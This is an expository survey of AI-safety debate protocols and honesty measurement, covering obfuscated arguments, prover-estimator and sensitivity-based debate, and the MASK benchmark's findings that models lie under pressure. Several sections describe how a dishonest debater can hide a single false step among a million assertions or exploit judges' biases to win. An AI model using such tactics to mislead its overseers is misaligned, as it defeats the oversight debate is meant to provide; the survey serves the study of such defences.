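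A limit on the honest prover's running time also affects which results are worth having. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues (2024) study a verifier that checks what an untrusted learner has inferred from data. In one of their protocols, the honest prover needs little more time than the learning algorithm it runs. Without the limit, the problem becomes trivial, because the verifier can handle any class of yes-or-no functions with a constant number of labelled examples. A completeness theorem of that kind is correct, but the prover it describes may be impossible to build.

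### Finding the better of two models

In its general form, the refereed learning protocol of Canetti and colleagues has this problem because of the precision it guarantees. The error rate of the model it picks can exceed the better model's by only a small factor, so if one model is perfect and the other errs on a single input, it must pick the perfect one. The honest prover therefore has to know exactly where the models disagree.

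Suppose there are two models, one of which is correct, and each outputs 1 on a single secret input of d bits and 0 on all others. A prover that can only run the models has no evidence about which is correct until it tries one of the two secret inputs, and there are 2^d inputs to try. Canetti and colleagues show that reading the models' full descriptions doesn't help in general either, because a fast protocol would also solve satisfiability quickly.

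To see why, take a formula F and build two models, "F and x" and "F and not x", where x is one of its variables. As in the graph game, a secret coin toss decides which of them is the truth, and then the protocol is run. If F is satisfiable, the models differ, and the protocol must pick the right one at least two times in three. If F is unsatisfiable, both models always output 0, so the protocol picks the right one exactly half the time. Enough repetitions distinguish the two cases.

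Knowing how the models work can greatly reduce the computation the provers need. If each model depends on only j of the d inputs, and the provers know which ones, they need to try at most 2^(2j) combinations. With 1,000 inputs and j = 10, that is about a million combinations instead of 2^1000. A prover that had only been told which model was better could not run the protocol, because it still could not count the points where the models disagree.

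The client can also accept a model whose error rate exceeds the better one's by up to a fixed amount η. The provers then only need to look up the correct answer at a number of random points proportional to 1/η². Halving η quadruples that number, but it does not depend on d.

### Does it help to know that the statement is true?

Learning that a particular theorem is true gives someone only one of the answers a decider could provide. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) asks whether that guarantee makes a proof easier to find. In the paper's initial game, a challenger generates a mathematical statement at random and a solver looks for a proof. The solver wins if it finds one or if the statement is false. The game is hard if no efficient solver wins with more than negligible probability. The question is whether, if a hard game exists,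 there must also be one in which the challenger generates only true statements.

The challenger must now ensure that each statement is true, but this restriction need not hamper it. It can generate the proof together with the statement, as when it multiplies two large primes and asks for the factors. Or it can choose a kind of problem that always has a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) of a finite game.

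Pass and Venkitasubramaniam prove that if NP contains problems that are hard on average, then at least one of these two methods produces hard problems. In that sense, true statements are no easier to prove. The equivalence has a small gap, since they assume hardness at every sufficiently large input length but derive it only at infinitely many lengths.

The theorem shows that some efficient way of generating hard true statements exists, but not that a given set of problems stays equally hard once someone removes the false ones. A prover that knows every statement is true may well save time on a particular set of exercises, but it can't count on that knowledge to lead it to a proof.

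## Why can a truthful debater lose for lack of ability?

A prover working alone has to build a proof. In a debate, it can also win by showing that its opponent's argument is wrong, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped would be easier. *AI safety via debate* proposes a zero-sum game in which the judge picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

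### Debaters with unlimited computing power

They also proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an idealised game, judged by a polynomial-time algorithm, in which optimal play over polynomially many steps gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It includes all of NP, and problems such as working out which player wins a board game of limited length if both play perfectly.

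The proof treats a debate as a chain of alternating choices. If only Alice speaks, she wins if there is a statement that makes the judge accept, as in NP. If Bob may reply, she needs a statement such that, for every reply, the judge still accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and any problem in PSPACE can be written as such a chain.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

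1. She has to split her count, and claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second number, which should be two.
2. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second number, which should be one.
3. She claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second number, which should be zero.
4. She claims that 15 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses.

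The judge has added a few numbers and tested one of them. For primes below 2^200, the debate would take 200 rounds, which is still easy for the judge. But Bob has to know in every round which of two counts is wrong, and the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2^100 steps. Suppose Alice can count this far and Bob can't, but he knows she is lying because a reliable source has told him the true total. She can give a true count for one half of each split, so he has to guess which half to dispute. Even if he can count the primes in any range of 2^50 numbers himself, he must guess right 150 times in a row to reach a range that small.

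The theorem avoids this case by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They warned that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he cannot refute, and proposed using the same network for both sides. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they thought would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater could therefore recognise a lie and still lose to it.

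A truthful debater can also lose because the rules limit what it can show. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues let two programs see a handwritten digit and reveal six of its pixels, three each, to a judge that could not see the rest. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. When shown six random pixels instead, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. With debate, the truthful side won on 88.9 per cent of the images, where an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the truthful side could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

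### One false statement among a million

Using the same network on both sides makes the debaters equally able, but the truthful one can still lose if a lie takes less ability to construct than to refute. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could construct such lies. They tested debate on physics problems, with human debaters and with judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. They changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from evading questions or shifting the meaning of their words. They found no fix for what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step.

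Their example from formal logic shows how to construct one. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F.

1. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She asserts "A" and "if A, then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which.
2. She supports "A" in the same way. She picks another even-odds statement B and asserts "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". She supports "if A, then F" with a third statement, C. Of the four new assertions, exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.
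3. She continues splitting in this way, and every level doubles the number of assertions without adding a second false one.

After 20 levels, the argument has 1,048,576 assertions at the bottom, and one of them is false. Alice writes only two assertions per level, or 40 in total, because the debate follows a single path down. Bob knows that F is false and therefore that the argument contains an error. If he has enough computing time to check 1,000 of the bottom assertions and nothing to guide his search, he finds the false one about once in a thousand debates. To have an even chance, he would have to check 524,288.

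Knowing that F is false does not help Bob, because choosing the right branch requires a different and much greater ability. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is composite, but finding its factors is far harder. Alice claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. If Bob could always tell which half of such an argument was false, he could find a factor by repeatedly moving X, much as the prover with the right decider found line 412. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to succeed in practice, since Bob could probably persuade a judge that the test is far easier to check than Alice's claims about factors. They are more worried about arguments that look like honest ones.

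An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. It then looks much the same to the judge as a dishonest argument of that kind.

| | Obfuscated argument | Long sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Flawed steps | A few, and neither debater knows where | None, though a few would be enough to ruin it |
| Search at random | Unlikely to find a flaw | Could not rule one out |
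| What the critic tells the judge | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Barnes and Christiano add the further condition that the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the critic would have found a flaw if there had been one. When all these conditions hold, no simple rule protects the truthful side. If the judge believes critics who cannot name a flaw, a liar can defeat any long sound argument, but if she doesn't, Bob loses to Alice's million assertions.

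In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. For problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, they saw no easy way to find the flaw except by examining every step. Honest arguments were also unwieldy. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. At its lowest level, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side. In another, the honest debater would probably have lost if a particular step had come up, because they had thought too little about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it.

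These observations come from a small group working on one subject. A reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. However, the problem does not depend on physics. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of an answer far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience with similar cases. In a debate, such an expert has to defend a true belief with an argument that isn't their reason for holding it, and may be no better than the opponent at finding errors in such arguments.

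Arguments that can survive some errors are much easier to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who rests a claim on a majority of 99 published papers. If she says that 66 support it and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says that exactly 50 support it, one bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

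Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can fully remove the difficulty if the protocol treats human judgement as a black box. If the sturdiest available argument still splits every claim into two parts that must both be true, finding a flaw at depth d takes a number of queries proportional to 2^d. At depth 20, Bob's search through about a million assertions is therefore close to the best he can do. Protocols such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) avoid the problem by limiting debate to sturdier arguments.

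### Assuming that debaters find every flaw

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, defends debate without relying on the PSPACE theorem. It assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every bad defeater has one too. In the essay's example, someone asks how to spend a $100 bill they found. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and the first replies that a friend could take the kitten.

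Alice's obfuscated argument satisfies this assumption because it has a defeater, which is to name the one false assertion out of 1,048,576. Bob loses because he can't find that assertion. The first comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the missing assumption. For debate to work, a correct answer must have a tree of subquestions that a human can check at every point, and the debaters must also be powerful enough to find the whole tree. A later comment in the same exchange weakens the second requirement, so that the debaters only have to find a defeater whenever one exists. The human only has to check a breakdown of the question, not think of one, because debate requires more of the debaters.

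Under the essay's scoring rule, a lack of ability can lead a truthful debater to concede. A debater gains one point when the judge accepts its objection and loses two when the opponent defeats its statement. Suppose Bob knows that Alice has lied. He expects to find a convincing objection 30 per cent of the time and Alice to overturn his objection with a false reply in 20 per cent of all cases. His expected score if he objects is 0.30 − 2 × 0.20, or −0.10. Conceding scores zero, so he does better to concede even though he knows Alice's statement is false.

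The essay's author also allows that true arguments may have false defeaters that fool the judge. The author concedes that if debaters could always find these, no judge could tell honest play from dishonest play, but prefers to assume that false defeaters are harder to find than true ones. Honesty then has an advantage only as long as the truthful debater's search is easier than the dishonest debater's.

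### Writing the whole argument out

A commenter on *Debate update* proposed a remedy. Each debater would first write out a complete argument in language the judge could understand, and the opponent could then quote any unsupported passage. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Three years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed a formal theory of debates with such a limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

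Their definition specifies an honest strategy for Alice and one for Bob. If the claim is true, honest Alice must get the verifier to accept it with probability at least c, which is more than one half, whatever Bob does. If the claim is false, honest Bob must keep that probability at or below s, which is less than one half, whatever Alice does. Both honest strategies must run in polynomial time, while the dishonest opponent may have unlimited computing power. Soundness in a debate fails if Bob can't carry out his strategy, whereas in a proof with one prover it depends only on the verifier's own checks.

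The verifier needs Bob because some steps of the argument call for human judgement, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues model as an oracle. Sum-check can't handle these steps because it needs a formula, and nobody has one for what a person will find convincing. The general theorems that make a single prover powerful are false when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle.

Both debaters receive a program, which may be a list of instructions in ordinary language. Some of its steps require a human judgement. The simplest protocol runs as follows.

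1. Alice carries out the program and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob carries out the same program, compares his results with hers, and names a step that she got wrong.
3. The verifier reads only what that step depends on and checks it, asking a human if the step calls for judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct and loses if it is not.

For the editor's 600-line proof, the program would decide whether the editor would accept that each line follows from the lines it cites. To pass the proof off as valid, Alice has to write "follows" beside line 412, where the error is. Bob goes through the same 600 lines, gets a different result at line 412 and points it out. The editor checks that line and rejects Alice's claim. Bob exposed the error by running a program, as the honest server does in refereed delegation.

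If the program takes T steps, each honest debater needs time proportional to T log T. The verifier needs a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. Alice cannot use the obfuscation trick because she has to write out every assertion at the start. If she writes a million, an honest Bob must have the resources to check them all.

But running the program takes more ability for the debaters than for a server, because they have to predict what a human would decide at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may overestimate what AI systems can do. Suppose the editor's proof is valid and an honest Alice predicts the editor's verdict on each of its 600 lines with 99.9 per cent accuracy and independent errors. The chance that she gets all 600 right is 0.999^600, or about 55 per cent. In the other 45 per cent of cases, a capable opponent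 can point to one of her mistakes and defeat a true claim.

People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second protocol in which Alice states probabilities. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters judge only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

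This protocol is efficient only if small errors in the probabilities have little effect on the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this effect with a number K. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of ratings grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the verifier tests Alice's estimate to within 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings with the protocol's written constants.

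Both protocols cover only questions whose whole argument a person could, in principle, read and check. This restriction reduces the class of problems debate can handle from PSPACE to roughly MA, the class whose yes answers have a polynomial-length written proof that a randomised verifier can check in polynomial time. A model that reaches a correct answer through a shortcut it cannot spell out cannot supply a transcript of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without such a transcript.

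Alice can also devise the plan herself, for instance by deciding how to review the caffeine studies and then arguing that her method is sound. But the time limit on the honest debaters then applies only after they have been given the plan and its justification. The theorem guarantees that they can defend a good plan efficiently, but it does not limit how long Alice may need to find one.

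## Can the rules spare the honest debater from outperforming its opponent?

Bob lost to Alice's million assertions because the rules required him to name the false one. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that difficulty by making Alice write out her whole argument, which limits debate to arguments short enough to write down. Their later protocol, prover-estimator debate, allows long arguments again. Bob now says how likely each statement is to be true instead of attacking one, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

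### Probabilities instead of a flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. In the debate below, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, about right or too low. She splits the claim into subclaims, whose answers settle the claim by an agreed rule.
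3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one bears on the truth of another. A second draw turns these into answers, and the rule combines them into an answer for the claim.
4. If that answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. She gains and loses nothing if she said "about right".
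5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it. At the bottom, a human judge's verdict replaces the draw.

The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round. If the factor is 4 and there are three levels of splitting, the bottom round counts in full, the rounds above it count for 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, and the opening reward is 1/256. Alice answers the bottom-level question afresh, without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt her account to the debate's path.

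In Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated argument, Alice rests a false claim F on two statements, "A" and "if A, then F", and neither debater knows which is false. Bob gives F probability 0 and each statement probability one half, and says the two are never both true. These probabilities are consistent, because F would need both statements. Alice must now pick a statement and say whether one half is too high or too low for it, and she can only guess. If she takes A to the judge and says "too low", she gains one half when A is true and loses one half when it is false, so her average gain is zero.

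The same reply works after 20 levels of splitting. Bob gives each of the 1,048,576 assertions at the bottom a probability of 1,048,575/1,048,576. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains about a millionth in almost every debate and loses almost 1 in the rare debate where she has picked the false assertion, so her average gain is again zero. Bob still doesn't know where the flaw is, but his probabilities reflect that accurately, so under these rules Alice can't exploit his ignorance unless she knows more than he does.

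### What it costs Bob

Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice cannot distinguish, on average, between the true answers and answers drawn at random from his probabilities. The main technical result of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that such a Bob exists for every fixed Alice and needs only limited computing beyond hers.

They measure his work as the size of a circuit in which each gate may consult Alice's strategy. If each claim splits into q subclaims, over d levels, and the question is n bits long, the corrected proof gives a size proportional to

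q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where η is the extra payoff that a dishonest Alice may still collect. The difficulty of the subclaims does not appear in the formula. If a subclaim is too hard for Alice, Bob doesn't have to solve it either.

Bob has to represent a probability for each of the 2^q possible combinations of answers to the q subclaims, so the first two factors grow from 1,536 at q = 3 to about 10.7 billion at q = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep q fixed as questions get longer. The allowance η also has to be small compared with the reward for honesty. If that reward is 1/256, then 1/η² must be larger than 65,536.

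The proof builds Bob by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which may take exponential computation to obtain, so nobody could run this procedure. The proof shows that a small enough Bob exists, but finding him is left to training. When Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training on small models in *When Debate Fails*, it did not produce truthful play.

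Bob also has to know what Alice knows. Suppose Alice had planted the false assertion herself and remembered where it was. She could steer the debate to it, say that Bob's probability of almost 1 was too high, and score almost 1 when the judge agreed with her. By exposing her own lie, she would score far more than an honest Alice does. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He thinks Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can attend to her thoughts or her context, but he expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

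Another reader asked what happens if people systematically rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so she could force Bob to contradict either the judge or his own earlier figures. Irving accepted that such a bias can defeat the method before the debate begins, because even examining every subclaim would then give the wrong answer.

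### What an honest Alice has to supply

An honest Alice needs an argument in which she can answer every subclaim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only a limited error about the claim they support.

Stability keeps a dishonest Bob from spreading his error so thinly that he escapes any penalty. Suppose Alice's claim is true, and Bob's probability for it is too low by 0.4. Suppose also that there are three levels of subclaims, and errors grow at most fourfold from each level to the one above. If Bob's figures are consistent, at least one subclaim must be off by 0.1, one below it by 0.025, and one at the bottom by 0.00625. Alice knows all the true answers, so she follows the largest error down and gains 0.00625 from the judge's verdict. Bob saved only 0.4/256, or about 0.0016, by disputing her opening claim. If he abandoned the lie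 halfway, he would contradict his earlier figure and be penalized for that.

The June 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem, and the corrected version of July 2026 changes the stability condition. As Barnes read the preprint's condition, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. No argument can meet this condition if Bob's errors can be correlated. If all the subclaims are true but he gives a 10 per cent chance that they are all false at once, he is off by 0.1 on every subclaim and also by 0.1 on the claim. The corrected proof lets errors grow by up to a factor ρ at each level and raises the stakes by the same factor each round. An honest Alice is then guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so her guaranteed payoff is lower for a more delicate argument.

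If an argument is more delicate than the rules assume, an honest Alice scores badly even though she is right. Suppose a true claim rests on 100 subclaims, all of which must hold, in a debate with one level of splitting and ρ set at 4. Alice should earn 1/16, or about 0.063. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the one. His figures are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the opening draw or the first round. Whichever subclaim she then picks, the judge finds it true. Bob had given it a 0.99 probability of being true, so she earns only 0.01, less than a sixth of the score she should get.

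An honest Bob would give these same figures if one of the 100 subclaims were false and nobody could tell which. The limit on Alice's payoff when she lies does not depend on stability, so a false claim with an unstable argument still fails. A developer who accepts only claims from debaters that earn the expected reward will miss some true answers, but an unstable argument won't lead them to accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety.

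That no longer holds if Alice gets her stability by voting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if every human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, the debate can replace each judgement with a majority vote among those pieces, so that a few errors don't change the outcome. But if three studies reuse the same faulty data, their shared error can decide the vote, and Alice can win with a wrong answer. The protocol doesn't check whether pieces of evidence are independent, so someone has to establish this by other means, and safety depends on their getting it right.

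Barnes praised the formal work in the comments, but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original problem was telling long, honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She does not think the new protocol solves the examples she and Christiano gave. She would like rules that also accept large, unstable arguments when the debaters understand the subject well enough to see quickly which branch would contain any flaw. Mathematicians often understand a proposed lemma this well, but nobody has that kind of understanding of which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048.

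In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would have seen the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. A debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like.

The theorem also requires that Alice be able to answer the subclaims, and Irving explained why. Without this requirement, she could restate almost any problem in the algebra that sum-check uses, where there would always be plenty of evidence to vote with. But she would then have to know values such as the −6 in the earlier example, which a decider doesn't supply.

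### Measuring how delicate an argument is

Li and colleagues give Bob a simpler task. He measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors, rejects it if it is too sensitive, and otherwise picks a subclaim at random. Their measure is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many places a randomised procedure must look at to check a proof. For a fixed set of subclaims, it equals the factor ρ in the corrected prover-estimator proof.

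Alice states an answer to each subclaim. A set of these answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form such a block, because correcting them gives the true conclusion. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If Bob uses weights with this total and picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, the chance that it falls in any given sensitive block is at least 1/ρ.

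In the example of the 99 papers, overturning a claimed majority of 66 takes 17 wrong answers, so Bob gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. This total is the sensitivity, and it gives him the one in four chance of catching a lie. The same calculation works for other majorities.

| Papers that Alice says support her claim | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Smallest chance of catching a lie with one pick |
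|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If the claim needed every one of the 99 papers, the sensitivity would be 99. The debate turns these numbers into a rule.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers those too. She loses at once if her answers to the subclaims don't yield her answer to the question.
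2. Bob computes the sensitivity. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim according to his weights, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.
4. At the bottom, the human judge decides whether Alice's last answer is right. She wins if it is.

A judge must also be able to see that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the question. Otherwise, Alice could support her claim with a majority of papers on some other topic.

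Suppose that each claim splits into 99 subclaims, over three levels, so that the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, statements at the bottom. If each split has a sensitivity of at most 4, a lie at the top leads to a false subclaim at each level with probability at least 1/4, so a single debate exposes it with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. An honest Alice with an argument of this kind never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer. Running up to 293 debates catches a liar with a probability of more than 99 per cent, and the judge makes at most 293 decisions instead of 970,299.

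### Two kinds of guarantee

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that once Alice's strategy is fixed, Bob has a strategy that limits her payoff, and his best strategy depends on hers. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other replies. In equilibrium, the leader makes the best commitment it can, given that the follower will reply as well as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

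Their guarantee is also an average over many questions. Suppose Alice answers 100 similar questions and gets 90 right, and neither debater can tell which ten are wrong. If Bob gives each answer a 90 per cent chance of being right, she can't exploit his figures. Her opening reward averages 0.9/256. It would be 1/256 if all her answers were correct, so she has a reason to improve, but nobody learns which ten were wrong.

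In the protocol of Li and colleagues, following the rules is a dominant strategy for each side, the best choice whatever the other side does. Bob's weights depend only on the argument in front of him, so he doesn't have to be trained against a particular Alice. The guarantee also holds for every individual question. If one of Alice's hundred answers is wrong, repeated debates on that question will expose it with high probability.

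The lower bound that Li and colleagues prove for black-box judgement also shows that no other protocol could do much better than theirs. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker, let it see the whole tree of subclaims, and count how many bottom-level judgements it consults. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, over d levels, a checker that errs at most 1 per cent of the time needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d judgements. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, it needs at least 63, compared with the 293 that the debates above may use.

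The proof supposes that a checker consults too few judgements. Some set of bottom-level answers would then reverse the conclusion if changed, but the checker will probably never consult them, so it cannot tell a true claim from a false one that differs only in those answers. The bottom-level questions must be distinct, since otherwise one judgement could settle many of them. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could open the black box, which would require something like reading the code that produces human judgement. They leave open whether a milder assumption might help.

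The bound counts both the judgements Bob consults and those the judge makes directly. The judge's share can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. But the result assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't help a Bob of limited ability.

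### The abilities that remain

Both protocols spare Bob from finding the flaw, but the honest roles still require different abilities.

| Honest role | What it must be able to do | What the rules spare it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice in prover-estimator debate | Construct a stable argument, answer every subclaim in it, and see where Bob's probabilities are furthest from the truth | Writing out the whole argument |
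| Bob in prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that Alice can't fault, which requires knowing about as much as she does | Finding the flaw |
| Alice in the protocol of Li and colleagues | Construct an argument whose sensitivity stays below the limit, and answer every subclaim that Bob might pick | Writing out the whole argument |
| Bob in the protocol of Li and colleagues | Compute the sensitivity of each split and pick subclaims with the right probabilities | Finding the flaw, and judging whether any subclaim is true |

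Li and colleagues' Bob resembles the honest server in refereed delegation. He follows a written procedure and needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but not its subject. Alice has no such procedure for finding her argument. In the three-level example, she has to answer questions about only 297 subclaims in any one debate, 99 at each level. But she can't know in advance which branch Bob will choose, so she has to be able to answer questions throughout the tree.

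Suppose the journal editor uses this protocol with a sensitivity limit of 4. If the proof is invalid and Alice has found the division by zero, she can argue from the single subclaim that line 412 does not follow. The sensitivity is 1, and she wins. If the proof is valid, the natural argument is that each of the 600 lines follows from the lines it cites. One bad line would overturn that conclusion, so the sensitivity is 600 and Alice loses before the editor checks any line. Even if Alice knows the proof is valid, she can't use it as her argument. She needs other evidence for the same conclusion, and enough of it that the conclusion still holds if some of the evidence is wrong.

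## Can a model's honesty be measured apart from its accuracy?

The editor can't tell from her record whether her prover misread line 430 or lied about it. Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to distinguish lies from mistakes. They ask a model about a fact both in a neutral setting and in a situation that rewards a false answer, then compare the replies.

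### How MASK works

Each item starts from a proposition with a blank in it, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 "was" or "was not" above 5 per cent. It also includes the true answer (the rate was 11.4 per cent), neutral questions about the proposition, and a human-written pressure prompt that describes a realistic situation in which a false statement would be useful. The prompt may ask the model to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or to defend something false that it said earlier. Of the 1,500 items, 1,000 are public. Ren and colleagues hold back the other 500 to detect models that do well only on the public ones.

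1. The experimenters give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement.
2. Separately, they ask about the proposition three times without pressure. If it is a yes-or-no proposition, they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. A second language model reads each reply and notes which answer it gives. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no answer.
4. A program compares the results. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and it is accurate if its neutral answer matches the truth.

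If the neutral answers conflict, or the model says it doesn't know, the item counts as "no belief". If the model avoids a clear answer under pressure, the item counts as evasion. Neither counts as a lie, and the honesty score is the share of items on which the model did not lie, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score.

A lie normally also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues choose situations, such as press statements, in which a false reply could plausibly deceive someone, rather than testing each reply for intent. They count only false assertions, so a prover that knew about line 412 and said nothing would not be lying by this measure. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones in 86.4 per cent of cases.

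### One item, four results

Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a press release on behalf of a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty. Four models could respond as follows.

| Result | Neutral answer | Press release |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and honest | Above 5 per cent | Above 5 per cent |
| Accurate but lying | Above 5 per cent | Not above 5 per cent |
| Inaccurate but honest | Not above 5 per cent | Not above 5 per cent |
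| Inaccurate and lying | Not above 5 per cent | Above 5 per cent |

The accurate liar and the honest but mistaken model publish the same false sentence, so we can distinguish them only by their neutral answers. The inaccurate liar publishes a true sentence that it does not believe. This politician gives it no reason to do that, but a charity that wanted poverty to look widespread might give it one.

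The honest but mistaken model can please the politician without lying, because it already believes what he wants to hear. An ignorant model can therefore seem more honest than a knowledgeable one under the same pressure.

The test for lying does not require the true answer, so it can be used on questions that nobody can check. The editor could ask her prover about the 600-line proof twice, once neutrally and once in a setting where approval pleases the authors, even if she doesn't know whether the proof is valid. If the verdicts differed, she would have reason to doubt the prover's sincerity. If they matched, she would learn less, since a model can give the same false answer both times.

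### Computing power, accuracy and lying

Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were generally more accurate but lied more often. Across 27 of the models they tested, the Spearman rank correlation with training computing power was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Ren and colleagues say they tested 30 models in total, although their full results list 32.

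Some individual results show how much the honesty score depends on evasion and missing beliefs. All figures except the Llama model's size are percentages.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

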